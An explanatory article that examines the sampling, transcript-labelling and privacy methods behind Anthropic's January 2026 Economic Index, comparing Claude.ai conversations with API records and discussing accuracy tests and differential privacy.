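# Consumer Claude.ai conversations and business API transcripts in Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index

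## The report, its two samples and what counts as one record

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and public datasets about how people and businesses use Claude, a family of large language models (programs that write text, including computer code, in reply to text). Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, compiles the Index from its own usage records. The fourth report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), compares how Claude was used during one week of November 2025 through a chat product that mostly serves individuals and a programming interface that mostly serves businesses.

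Claude.ai is a website and app where a person types a message, reads the reply and often types again. It is free with limits on use, and Anthropic sells two subscriptions, Pro and Max, that raise the limits. The API (application programming interface) has no chat window and instead lets customers' programs send requests to Claude. A retailer might write software that sends each customer's email to Claude to be classified as a complaint or a question, then files the email accordingly, perhaps without anyone reading the exchange. API customers pay by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one, while Claude.ai subscribers pay a flat fee. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) call the API a "fundamentally different product experience" in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*.

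In its summary of the January report, Anthropic (2026) expects tasks to move from Claude.ai to the API as Claude becomes more reliable at them. It would treat such a move as an early sign of wider economic effects, because so much of AI's effect on productivity depends on businesses adopting it. Detecting the move requires two samples that measure the same thing in the same way. These two do so only in part, and they differ most in what Anthropic counts as one record.

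### The series so far

The public dataset's release list (Anthropic, 2025) dates the first release to 10 February 2025. That release matched Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to work tasks. A second release followed on 27 March 2025, with data from the weeks around the launch of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The third report, in September 2025, was the first to include API data. Appel and colleagues sampled both channels in August for it and also broke down Claude.ai use by country and US state. The January 2026 report did the same with November data and added the "economic primitives" of its title, which are simple measures such as how long a task would take a person alone and whether Claude completed it. Two more reports have followed. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March 2026, drew the same two kinds of sample from the week of 5 to 12 February.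 The June 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to separate ordinary chat from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and from the rest of the API traffic.

### How Anthropic drew the samples

| | Claude.ai sample | API sample |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One million records | One million records |
| Dates | 13 to 20 November 2025 | 13 to 20 November 2025 |
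| Source | Free, Pro and Max plans | Anthropic's own ("first-party") API |
| One record | A whole conversation | One prompt and its response |
| Anthropic's other name for it | Consumer data | Enterprise data |
| Stated exclusions | Content flagged as a potential safety violation | None stated |
| Location of use | Countries and regions | Worldwide total only |
| Token counts and cost | Not published | Published by task, relative to the average |

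Both samples come from the same week, so a product launch or school holiday between sampling dates cannot explain a gap between the channels. Anthropic notes that most of the sampled use ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet models sit between the cheaper Haiku and the more capable Opus. The sampling week ended just before the release of Opus 4.5. The January report has no breakdown of models by channel, so the share of use on Sonnet 4.5 may differ between API customers and chat users.

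Anthropic chose to make the two samples the same size, so their sizes don't show how much traffic each channel has. Both samples are large enough that chance is a minor concern. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error in a simple random sample of one million is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. A difference of several points between the samples therefore reflects a real difference between the two pools of records. It is harder to account for which records were in each pool to begin with.

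Anthropic sampled Claude.ai conversations at random from that week, then removed content flagged as a potential trust and safety violation, meaning a possible breach of its rules on harmful use. Some abuse seems to have got through the filter. Anthropic leaves Wyoming and the Seychelles out of its geographic analyses because a large fraction of their traffic that week was abusive. Because the sample was drawn by conversation rather than by user, a heavy user can appear several times, but Anthropic writes that its earlier work found no substantive difference between sampling this way and sampling evenly across users.

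Anthropic describes the API sampling frame less precisely. Its description of the safety filter is in a footnote to the geography chapter, which uses only Claude.ai data. The footnote doesn't mention the API, which could mean that no filter applied to API data or just that the API wasn't relevant to that chapter. In September, Appel and colleagues disclosed that they had sampled from a pool of API customers who made up roughly half of first-party API usage. For November, Anthropic writes only of a million transcripts from "our first-party (1P) API traffic", so we don't know whether it used the same pool, a wider one or all customers. Anthropic also doesn't say how many customers the million records came from. A few large customers could account for a good part of them, since a random sample of records includes each customer in proportion to the requests it sends.

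A smaller discrepancy is that the report includes Max among the plans in the chat sample, while Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), the notes that accompany the January dataset, labels the sample "Claude AI (Free and Pro)". The August sample did cover only Free and Pro, so the label is probably left over from then, and the report's wording is the better guide.

The data also cover only one week. That week includes a weekend, when people use Claude differently. Anthropic reports that in the June data, personal use rose from around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on Saturdays and Sundays. But a single week cannot average out seasonal changes. Coursework made up a smaller share of Claude.ai use in February 2026 than in November 2025, and Anthropic attributes part of that fall to students in several countries being on holiday.

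### O*NET tasks and occupation groups

To compare a million exchanges, Anthropic labels each record with a task from O*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation by the tasks that people in it perform. Each task is a short phrase. The most common one in both November samples is about modifying software to correct errors. Others are much narrower, such as computing the moisture or salt content of food products, which the database lists only for food science technicians. Claude picks the task that fits each record, using a method described in the next section. The Claude.ai sample includes more than 3,000 different tasks.

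Tasks are grouped into occupations, and occupations into the 22 major groups of the Standard Occupational Classification, which US government statisticians use. These groups include "Computer and Mathematical" and "Office and Administrative Support". To calculate a group's percentage of use, Anthropic adds up the records whose tasks are typical of jobs in that group. Anthropic's notes define this percentage over classified tasks only, so the total excludes records for which Claude found no suitable task.

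A match describes the work but gives little information about the worker. The clearest example is the group "Educational Instruction and Library". Anthropic explains that on Claude.ai this group consists mostly of help with coursework and review, along with writing teaching materials. A sixteen-year-old who asks Claude to explain a chemistry problem therefore adds to the share of a group made up of teachers and librarians, because explaining chemistry is a teacher's work.

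The records are also coarse. Anthropic gives the example of debugging, where a record could cover a small fix to one function or the reworking of an entire codebase. These have very different consequences for how many programmers a firm needs. This is one reason Anthropic added measures of time and difficulty in January.

Both samples use the same O*NET list, so tasks can be compared across the channels. Comparing reports takes more care because in March 2026 Anthropic switched its figure for computer and mathematical work from the 2010 edition of the occupation codes to the 2019 edition. A small shift in that group between January and March may therefore be partly due to the new codes.

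### A conversation against a single exchange

Suppose a programmer needs ten turns with Claude to fix a bug. She pastes in an error message, tries Claude's suggestion, reports that the program now fails somewhere else, and continues until it runs. On Claude.ai, all ten turns are part of one conversation, which counts as one record, with one O*NET task and one judgement about whether Claude completed the job.

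If the same ten turns go through the API instead, from a coding tool that the programmer's employer has built, each turn is a separate request. Anthropic says these requests "arrive independently, with no metadata linking them to prior exchanges". It cannot put the session back together, so the job becomes ten records, each with its own task and its own judgement of success. A random sample could include any number of them from none to ten, but with heavy traffic it would rarely include more than one. That one might be turn six, when the programmer is still looking for the fault. Anthropic acknowledges that some API records come from the middle of a session, but does not give the proportion.

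It is also unclear how much of the session a mid-session record contains. The API keeps no memory between requests, so for Claude to follow a conversation, the application has to resend the earlier turns with each new message. A record of turn six could therefore include turns one to five in its prompt. Anthropic describes its API records as "isolated user-assistant pairs" but does not specify whether a pair includes the resent history.

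The unit counted as one record changes how much each job weighs in the totals. In an invented week with 90 translations of one turn each and 10 debugging jobs of ten turns each, debugging makes up 10 of 100 records (10%) if each conversation is a record, but 100 of 190 (about 53%) if each exchange is. In general, if a type of job occurs *n* times and takes *k* requests on average, its share of conversations is *n* / Σ*n* and its share of API records is *nk* / Σ*nk*, with both sums running over all types of job. Converting one share into the other requires *k* for every type of job on the API, which can't be calculated when requests from the same job aren't linked.

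Many API jobs take only one request. For example, Anthropic found that one use in the November API sample was sorting emails into preset categories, where a single prompt and response complete the job. But the two samples count such work differently. If someone pastes twenty emails into a Claude.ai conversation and asks for them to be sorted, that produces one record, whereas a firm's program that sends the same emails one at a time produces twenty. An API record may therefore be a complete piece of work or a fragment of one, and the published data do not show which.

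Anthropic's terms don't always distinguish the two kinds of record. Some figure captions in the January report refer to shares of "conversations" on both platforms, and elsewhere the report uses "transcripts" for either kind. The dataset notes do distinguish them, using "conversations" for Claude.ai and "records" for the API.

### Consumers, enterprises and the people in neither sample

Anthropic also calls the Claude.ai sample "consumer data" and the API sample "enterprise data", because each "mostly represents" that kind of use. The word "mostly" is needed because both names describe the channel a request came through, and the person who sent it may not fit the name.

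An office worker who pays for a Pro plan and uses it to draft her employer's contracts counts as a consumer under this scheme. Claude classified 46% of Claude.ai use in the sample as work. A lone developer who uses the API for a hobby project counts as enterprise, so "companies and developers", the phrase Appel and colleagues use when they introduce the API data, is a more accurate description than "enterprise". Conversations that consumers have with a shop's support assistant or a tutoring app that runs on Claude also fall in the enterprise sample, because they reach Claude through the shop's or the app's API account.

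Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans give an organisation's staff the same kind of chat product that individuals get on Claude.ai. The January report lists Free, Pro and Max as the plans in its sample, and the dataset notes list even fewer. Staff on Team and Enterprise plans do not use the API when they chat, so on these definitions they are in neither sample. They are the clearest case of businesses using Claude by conversation. Without them, the comparison is between individuals who chat and businesses that mostly run software, so the samples differ in both who uses Claude and how they use it.

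The API sample also leaves out firms that reach Claude through another company's cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex. In a footnote to the March report, Anthropic defines first-party API traffic as requests made directly through its own interface, as distinct from those third-party platforms. The January report uses the term without defining it, and there is no sign that the meaning changed in between. Large companies with existing cloud contracts may well be over-represented among the missing firms, but Anthropic publishes no figures on this.

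The documents don't state whether the November sample includes Claude Code, an agent system in which Claude carries out a programming job over many steps with little supervision. Neither the January report nor its dataset notes mention it. A footnote in the March report states that the February 2026 data include Claude Code, and the main text adds that it "has grown to represent a large share of sampled traffic" on the API. Growth from a smaller share suggests that some Claude Code use was already in the November sample. But the same wording would fit if Anthropic had first included it in February, and the footnote's absence from the January report is slight evidence for that reading. On balance, the November sample seems more likely than not to include Claude Code, at an unknown share.

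The answer affects the count because Claude Code breaks a coding job into smaller API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. If those calls were in the November sample, one instruction from a programmer could have produced many records, and the ten-turn debugging job could have produced far more than ten.

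## How Claude labels transcripts that no researcher reads

Claude, rather than anyone at Anthropic, read the two million records and answered a fixed set of questions about each one. The published figures are totals and averages of its answers. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described the system that organises this work. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. They kept people out of the process partly because of the volume, but also because users tell Claude private things about themselves and their businesses, and because human reviewers would face repetitive and sometimes distressing material.

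### One conversation from start to finish

Suppose a woman who lets out a flat in Leeds opens Claude.ai during the sampling week. She pastes in a letter from her tenant about a boiler that has failed twice, with the tenant's name on it. She asks Claude to draft a reply and then to make the tone warmer. Finally, she asks how to bleed a radiator. Her conversation ends up in the random sample.

The system gives Claude the conversation along with questions that Anthropic's researchers wrote beforehand. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) calls each question a "facet". Some facets have a fixed list of answers. For example, Claude might label a conversation about letting a flat "personal" rather than "work" or "coursework", although letting a flat is also a kind of business. Other facets require a number, such as how long the job would take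 someone without AI, and Claude might answer half an hour. A few facets, such as the number of messages the user sent, don't need Claude because an ordinary program can count them. The system tallies or averages all the answers.

Claude also matches the conversation to an O*NET task from a fixed list, but this list has nearly 20,000 task statements, too many to include in a single prompt. For the first Index release, Anthropic arranged them in a tree, so that Claude picks a broad branch, then a narrower one, then a task. The landlady's conversation might be matched to a property manager's task about resolving complaints, but Claude couldn't select that task if it chose the wrong branch at the first step.

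Open questions take more steps. When asked what the user wants done, Claude writes a sentence, perhaps "draft a courteous reply to a tenant about a boiler repair". Its instructions tell it to leave out private information, so it should omit the tenant's name and the city. It may also omit the radiator, because one sentence has to summarize the whole conversation.

A second, smaller model turns that sentence into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Sentences with similar meanings get similar coordinates, so the boiler letter lies close to other people's letters to tenants. The system then groups the sentences with an algorithm called k-means. It places *k* centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres settle. In symbols, it tries to make

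Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

as small as it can, where xᵢ is the embedding of sentence *i* and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of the group that contains it. Tamkin and colleagues set *k* according to the size of the dataset, sometimes at many thousands.

Which conversations are placed near each other depends on the question the researchers ask. If they had asked about the user's style of prompting, the boiler letter might have been placed near a request for a wedding speech, because both users pasted in a text and asked for a warmer tone.

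Next, the system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, Claude reads a sample of the one-sentence summaries and writes a title and a short description, such as "Draft correspondence between landlords and tenants". Using another prompt, Claude checks the descriptions for private details and removes any group that fails. The system also sorts the groups into broader ones, and the January dataset has three such levels.

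Anthropic's researchers see the titles, descriptions and totals. The landlady's conversation adds one to the counts for its group, for personal use and for an O*NET task, and her half hour goes into an average. A few staff can open actual conversations for other purposes, such as enforcing Anthropic's rules.

The system loses detail at every level. Tamkin and colleagues ran it on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in which one user had asked, in broken English, how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Claude summarised the request correctly, and the system placed it in a group about developing language models, then in a broader one about machine learning, and finally under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A question about which everyday concepts are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real"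 went under the same top heading.

The process is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 to process at 2024 prices, $45 of which paid for Claude to read the conversations. That estimate assumed one short summary per conversation and a small model, Claude 3 Haiku. For the January report, Anthropic used the larger Sonnet 4.5 and asked many more questions, so the cost per record was presumably higher.

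### How small a published group can be

The January data leave out any cell (a combination such as one country and one O*NET task) with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than 5 accounts. Request clusters, the groups that k-means finds, need at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from the tool, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum, a tenth of the January figure for clusters.

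These limits remove little from the worldwide Claude.ai figures. A cluster of 500 conversations is 0.05% of a million, and a task with 15 is 0.0015%. Appel and colleagues base the January report's worldwide averages on 999,875 conversations, so almost none dropped out of those averages.

The 15-conversation minimum for each task removes a far larger share of the data for small countries. Anthropic reports figures for a country once it has 200 conversations in the sample. In a country with exactly 200, a task would need 7.5% of them to meet the minimum. The most common task in the worldwide sample, correcting errors in software, has about 6%, so if that country used Claude as the world does, even its most common task would be missing from the published data.

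The dataset's label "not_classified" covers both records that the system filtered out for privacy and records that it could not classify. Someone who finds a large "not_classified" share for a country therefore can't tell whether people there used Claude in unusual ways or whether there were too few of them to pass the privacy filter. A separate label, "none", covers cases where Claude looked for a fitting answer and found none.

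Anthropic does not say whether the same minimums applied to the API sample. It states them in conversations and accounts, which are the natural units for Claude.ai. For the API, it says only that it analysed the data "using privacy-preserving methods". Some minimum very probably applied, since dropping small groups is a standard step in the tool. The smallest API cluster that the January report cites, about managing calendars and booking appointments, has 0.16% of the sample, or about 1,600 records. That is well above 500, but Anthropic may have chosen this example for reasons unrelated to any minimum.

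The minimum number of accounts matters more on the API, where one customer's program can produce 500 nearly identical records. An API account may also belong to a firm with thousands of users.

### The nine new questions

Anthropic measured the January report's five primitives with nine classifiers, each a question that Claude answers about a transcript. Anthropic used the same nine for both samples.

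| Primitive | Measure | What Claude judges | Form of answer | Reasons in writing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time without AI | How long a person would need alone | Number | Yes |
| Task complexity | Time with AI | How long a person needs when working with AI | Number | Yes |
| Task complexity | Multitasking | Whether the record has one task or several | Category | No |
| Skills | Ability without AI | Whether the user could have done the task without Claude | Category | No |
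| Skills | Human education | Years of schooling needed to understand the prompt | Number | No |
| Skills | AI education | Years of schooling needed to understand Claude's reply | Number | No |
| Use case | Use case | Work, coursework or personal | Category | No |
| AI autonomy | AI autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude | Scale of 1 to 5 | Yes |
| Task success | Task success | Whether Claude completed the task | Category | No |

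Anthropic publishes the full prompts in an online appendix to the dataset. The table follows the January report's account of the measures, which differs in two places from the one-line definitions in the dataset notes. The notes define ability without AI as "Whether a human could complete the task without AI assistance", while the report's chapter on the measures refers to the users themselves. Some human could write almost any legal letter, but many people who ask Claude for one couldn't, so the two definitions could produce very different answers.

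The second difference is that the notes define the human education measure as the years of education "required for the task", while the report defines it as the years needed to understand the prompt. A ten-year-old can understand the question "Is this mole dangerous?", but answering it well takes a medical degree. The report's definition is safer to rely on because the report repeats it in the chapter on geography. Under that definition, a low score means that the prompt was easy to understand, even if the task was hard.

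Small changes in a prompt's wording can make a measure unusable. In 2026 Anthropic ran the tool for three outside research groups. It removed all the results for one question from an Oxford team's data because its staff strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

### The 2024 accuracy tests

To test the system, Tamkin and colleagues had human raters compare 200 conversations, stripped of account details, with Claude's summaries of them. Half were a random sample from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans, and half were conversations that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged. The raters judged the summaries accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Because the random sample had only 100 conversations, the 93% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations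 on several topics and left out some of the requests.

The raters also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 groups. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there, and the mistakes were often subtle. For example, a group about business case studies might include a request to analyse a stock for another reason. Among the groups from random conversations, 99% had accurate titles.

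If 93% of summaries and 97% of assignments are correct, and the two kinds of error are independent, both steps are correct for about 90% of conversations (0.93 × 0.97).

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process by having Claude invent 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. After the system had summarised and grouped the conversations, they gave it the 20 topics and had it assign each group to one. It got 94% of the conversations right, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, which the researchers attributed partly to Claude's evasiveness and partly to overlap between the topics.

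The 94% figure probably overstates the system's accuracy a little. An invented conversation about retirement savings starts from that topic and tends to stick to it, while a real one may wander. The test also used only 20 broad topics, so a conversation could be put in slightly the wrong group and still count as correct.

A more serious limit is that these tests covered only what conversations were about. Anthropic warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures to support questions that have Claude judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. Task success is a judgement of a model's behaviour, so the 94% figure doesn't show how reliably Claude labels it. The tests also used only Claude.ai conversations, so even the topic figures don't cover business API transcripts.

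One 2024 test did cover a judgement, how concerning a conversation was. Claude rated each of the 200 conversations from 1 to 5, and people rated the same conversations. The Spearman correlation between the ratings was 0.84. This measure compares only the order in which two raters rank things, with 1 meaning identical order and 0 meaning no relation. If Claude had rated every conversation one point higher than the people did, the correlation would have been 1.

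### How Anthropic tested the January questions

Anthropic tested the new classifiers for Claude.ai by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations that users had sent in as feedback, which gave staff permission to read them. For the API, it used a mix of internal and synthetic data. Anthropic acknowledges that neither set fully represents real traffic.

The Claude.ai test is biased because people tend to send feedback when a reply is very good or very bad, and clear successes and failures are easier to judge than a half-finished essay. A classifier may therefore do better on feedback conversations than on ordinary ones. The API test is even weaker because it may include no records from paying customers. Anthropic's account of the validation doesn't give the number of test records or the rate of agreement for any of the nine measures.

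Anthropic revised or discarded the classifiers that did badly. For some measures, including task success, a simple question matched the human ratings better than a detailed one did. Anthropic took the two time measures from its earlier work on productivity with minimal changes.

Anthropic also tested each question with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. It kept the reasoning only for time without AI, time with AI and AI autonomy, where it made Claude's answers substantially better. The January report doesn't explain why those three improved. It probably helped because estimating hours means breaking a job into steps and adding them up, and rating autonomy means checking who made each decision in a conversation. It is usually obvious whether a conversation is coursework. Written reasoning also adds expense, since output cost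 five times as much as input in the 2024 price estimates, so there was little point in using it on two million records for questions where it barely helped.

Outside data also give some support. Anthropic reports that its education measure rises with the share of workers in an occupation with at least a bachelor's degree, according to US survey data. In the earlier productivity work, Claude's time estimates correlated with the actual time spent on software tasks. Both checks test whether higher scores go with higher real values. Anthropic suspects that the education measure is somewhat too low for many tasks.

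### What "directionally accurate" allows

Anthropic describes all nine classifiers as "directionally accurate" but not exact. This means that if one group of records has a higher average than another, it probably does have more of what is being measured, but both averages and the gap between them may be wrong. For example, Claude could be right that software jobs take longer than household ones but wrong about the hours for each.

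Comparing two channels takes a further assumption, which is that Claude makes the same mistakes on both. Let *p* be the true share of records that are work. Suppose Claude labels a fraction *a* of the work records as work, and wrongly labels a fraction *b* of the others as work too. The share that Anthropic reports is then

*q* = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*

If *a* and *b* are the same on Claude.ai and the API, the reported gap is (*a* − *b*) times the true gap. The reported gap is therefore too small, but it has the same sign as the true gap as long as *a* is larger than *b*.

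If Claude's error rates differ between the two channels, it can report a gap where there is none. Suppose 60% of records on each channel are work. On Claude.ai, Claude recognises 90% of the work and labels 10% of the rest as work, so the reported share is 58%. API prompts often include a company's instructions and look businesslike whatever the end user is doing, so suppose Claude recognises 98% of the work there but labels 40% of the rest as work. The reported share is then about 75%, which is 17 points higher than on Claude.ai even though the true shares are equal.

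These error rates are invented, and there is no evidence that the real ones differ this much. But Anthropic validated the classifiers on different kinds of data for the two channels and hasn't published *a* or *b* for either. A larger sample wouldn't reduce a consistent labelling error. Big gaps between the channels are therefore much safer to interpret than small ones, especially where the label depends on context that a single API exchange may lack. Task success is the most vulnerable label, because the exchange may come from the middle of a job.

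### Known errors

Anthropic estimates that, as of May 2026, roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span more than one topic. This fits the November sample, where 9% of conversations were marked as having several tasks on the multitasking question. These conversations are a common source of labeling problems because the tool gives each conversation a single description and places it in a single cluster. The landlady's radiator question would therefore not appear in the request clusters, and neither would the second task in perhaps one conversation in ten. An API record is one exchange, so it may have less room for a second topic.

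Claude also answers when it has little to go on. In an example Anthropic invented, researchers ask about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might conclude that someone who only wants book recommendations prefers sitting still. Anthropic advises researchers to offer an "n/a" option or filter conversations first. The January questions vary in this respect. For the older question about how people work with Claude, 3.0% of Claude.ai conversations fit none of the five types on offer. But the three use cases add up to 100% of Claude.ai use (46% work, 19% coursework and 35% personal), with no visible share for unclear conversations.

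The request clusters are less stable than the fixed categories. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, partly because Claude words its summaries differently each time. Tamkin and colleagues also found that types of conversation blend into one another, so the algorithm has to draw boundaries where there are no natural ones. Letters to tenants could form one cluster in one run and be split between "property management" and "polite complaints" in the next. For this reason, Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what a category contains. A difference in O*NET tasks between the two channels is therefore better evidence than a difference in the size of two similar-sounding clusters.

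The labelling model also changed, from Sonnet 4 in the September 2025 report to Sonnet 4.5 in January's. Anthropic had found earlier that different models can label the same material differently, though it calls the effects modest. It gives this warning in a note to its figures on users who hand Claude a whole task. Their share on Claude.ai fell by seven percentage points between August and November, and some of that fall could come from the change of model. Relabelling the August conversations with Sonnet 4.5 would show how much, but the January report doesn't include this test.

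Sonnet 4.5 labelled both of the November samples, so the switch can't explain a gap between Claude.ai and the API within the January report. Most of the use in those samples was also of Sonnet 4.5, so its labels for task success usually applied to its own work.

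## How well the method protects users and business customers

Appel and colleagues call the transcripts behind the January report "anonymized" and their groupings of them "privacy-preserving". Companies use such words for measures that protect users to very different degrees, from deleting names to offering a mathematical guarantee.

### Removing names, aggregating, anonymity and differential privacy

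Removing names means deleting details that directly identify someone, as Claude does when it leaves the tenant's name and the city out of its summary of a Leeds landlady's conversation about her boiler. This often isn't enough to prevent identification. If she had mentioned that she was a member of parliament who let out the flat above a bakery, a neighbour could recognise her from a summary without names.

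Aggregating means publishing totals for groups, for example that 600 conversations in a week were about letters to tenants. Published totals can reveal a withheld figure by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations with 70% rated "low" for frustration and 29% "medium". The tool suppresses the remaining 1% because it is so small, but a reader can work out that one conversation was rated "high". Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it exposes a fact about someone identifiable.

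Anonymity is judged by the published data, regardless of the steps the publisher took to protect it. In August 2026, Anthropic adopted three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. The data must not contain a combination of attributes unique to one person (isolation), match information held elsewhere about the same person (linkage), or support a specific conclusion about an individual (inference). Suppose a table showed a single conversation from a small town about evicting a tenant who keeps snakes. That row would isolate one person, and a reader who had seen the landlady complain on a local forum about snakes could link the row to her and infer that she was planning an eviction.

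Whether data are anonymous therefore depends on what outsiders already know, which a publisher can only guess. Differential privacy avoids the guess by limiting how much any one record can change the output. Let *x* be a dataset and *x′* the same dataset with one record added or removed. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible outputs,

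Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

ε is called the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no output is more than about 1.1 times as likely with the landlady's conversation in the data as without it. A reader of the output can hardly tell whether she was in the sample, let alone what she wrote, no matter what else the reader knows. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, so the guarantee is much weaker.

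Procedures usually meet the limit by adding random noise. For a single count, ε = 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That would make no visible difference to the count for the most common task on Claude.ai, which has around 60,000 records, but it would be about as large as the count for a task with 15 records.

The January report relies on removing names and aggregating, without differential privacy. Tamkin and colleagues explained in 2024 that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to a tool that produces rich text descriptions, so they combined several imperfect safeguards and measured how much private information got through. Their explanation fits the request clusters better than the report's main tables, which are counts in fixed categories. Anthropic could probably have added noise to the worldwide counts with little loss of accuracy, although every further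 table from the same records uses up more of the privacy budget.

### URANIA, a system with a guarantee

*Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, presents a differentially private system that does the same job as Anthropic's tool. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private insight methods, describes URANIA as a differentially private version of Clio, as Anthropic's tool was previously called.

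URANIA summarises and embeds conversations much as Anthropic's tool does. It then finds group centres with a noisy form of k-means, adds noise to the group sizes, and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. For the remaining groups, a model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes a description of each group from those keywords alone.

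In the framework Knop and Liu (2025) describe in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, the model that writes the published text never sees a conversation. They point out that the privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model obeying an instruction to leave out private details. Anthropic's tool relies on such an instruction, which a new model may follow better or worse than the last one.

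The guarantee makes the results less useful. Liu and colleagues ran URANIA on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio. URANIA covered 91% of the copy's topics with no noise, 72% at the loosest privacy setting, and 8% at the strictest. It produced about 3,700 groups at the loosest setting and about 300 at the strictest. Adding up the budgets for the separate steps gives a total ε of about 17 for the loosest setting and 5 for the strictest, so even the strictest setting, which missed nearly all the topics, had a fairly weak guarantee.

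The descriptions also became vaguer. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, URANIA filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", while the non-private system filed it under Russian language support. A language model acting as judge still preferred URANIA's descriptions in 62 to 70% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would mind the lost detail more.

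Differential privacy may be more practical than it appears from those experiments. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied URANIA to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. It still obtained roughly 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, which limits the factor to 1.04. The large sample probably helped, since the noise needed for a given ε does not grow with the number of conversations. However, the noise prevented precise comparisons of prompt length and complexity. Each January sample is about half the size of the Gemini sample, so a differentially private Economic Index looks feasible, with less detail for small countries and rare tasks.

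Even this guarantee covers only one conversation at a time. For someone with *k* conversations in the data, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(*k*ε). At ε = 0.04, the factor is 2.7 for a person with 25 conversations, which is still useful, but e^40 for an API customer with 1,000 records, which is no protection. To protect business customers, a system would have to limit each account's total influence, and Liu and colleagues list the equivalent problem for individual users as unsolved.

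### What Anthropic allows itself to do with each kind of data

Anthropic distinguishes analysing conversations in aggregate from training models on them. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's privacy policy let it study aggregated and anonymised interactions for patterns, and that it did not train its generative models on users' conversations by default. For a 2026 study, Anthropic sampled Claude Code sessions only from consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. It mentions no such condition for the Claude.ai conversations in the same project.

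Tamkin and colleagues left all API, Team and Enterprise customers out of their published results, saying that the study was about individual use. They did run the tool on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only a small number of authorised staff could see those results. Less than a year later, however, Anthropic published API figures in the September 2025 Index report.

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, as it stood in November 2025, refers to "our products" in general and sets no separate rules for consumer chats and API data. Anthropic promises there that when it uses Clio for research, its employees will have no access to raw conversations or customer-specific data, and that it will never analyse a particular customer's behaviour. It also reserves the right to share aggregate results with outsiders and the public, as it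 did in January 2026.

These commitments cover research and product analysis. Anthropic also runs a version of the tool for safety work, and authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts. A customer who sends confidential material through the API therefore relies on Anthropic's internal access controls as well as on its publications keeping that material private.

Tamkin and colleagues excluded organisations that have agreements under which Anthropic does not retain their data. Anthropic probably did the same in November 2025, in which case the API sample leaves out some of the businesses that care most about secrecy.

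Businesses can be harmed even when no person is identifiable. Suppose a toy company uses the API to write packaging text for a doll it plans to launch next Christmas. The description "Write packaging text for a talking doll that teaches Welsh" contains nothing about any individual, so it could pass all three tests of personal anonymity, but a competitor who recognised the company would learn its plans.

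Anthropic lists "organizational disclosure", such as revealing a company's unannounced product plans, among the harms it wants to prevent, and classes it as a matter of commercial confidentiality. The 2024 definition of private information also covered organisations, down to a business with 15 staff. But the instructions in an API request are often part of the customer's product, so an accurate description of the request may reveal how the product works.

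### Anthropic's own tests in 2024

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at each stage for a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. They had Claude score texts from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (entirely general). They considered a score of 3, for details that fit a few thousand people, acceptable.

About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2 for privacy, compared with about 1.5% of Claude's summaries of them. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 15,000 summaries containing private information, so privacy depends heavily on the later steps. Almost all the final group descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower.

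Because Claude did the scoring, the researchers tested Claude on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained private information. It classified 98% correctly. The researchers created the examples with private information by inserting invented details, such as names, addresses or financial information, into harmless descriptions. The test therefore shows that Claude notices private details when they are fairly explicit. It did not include business data or anyone trying to extract information.

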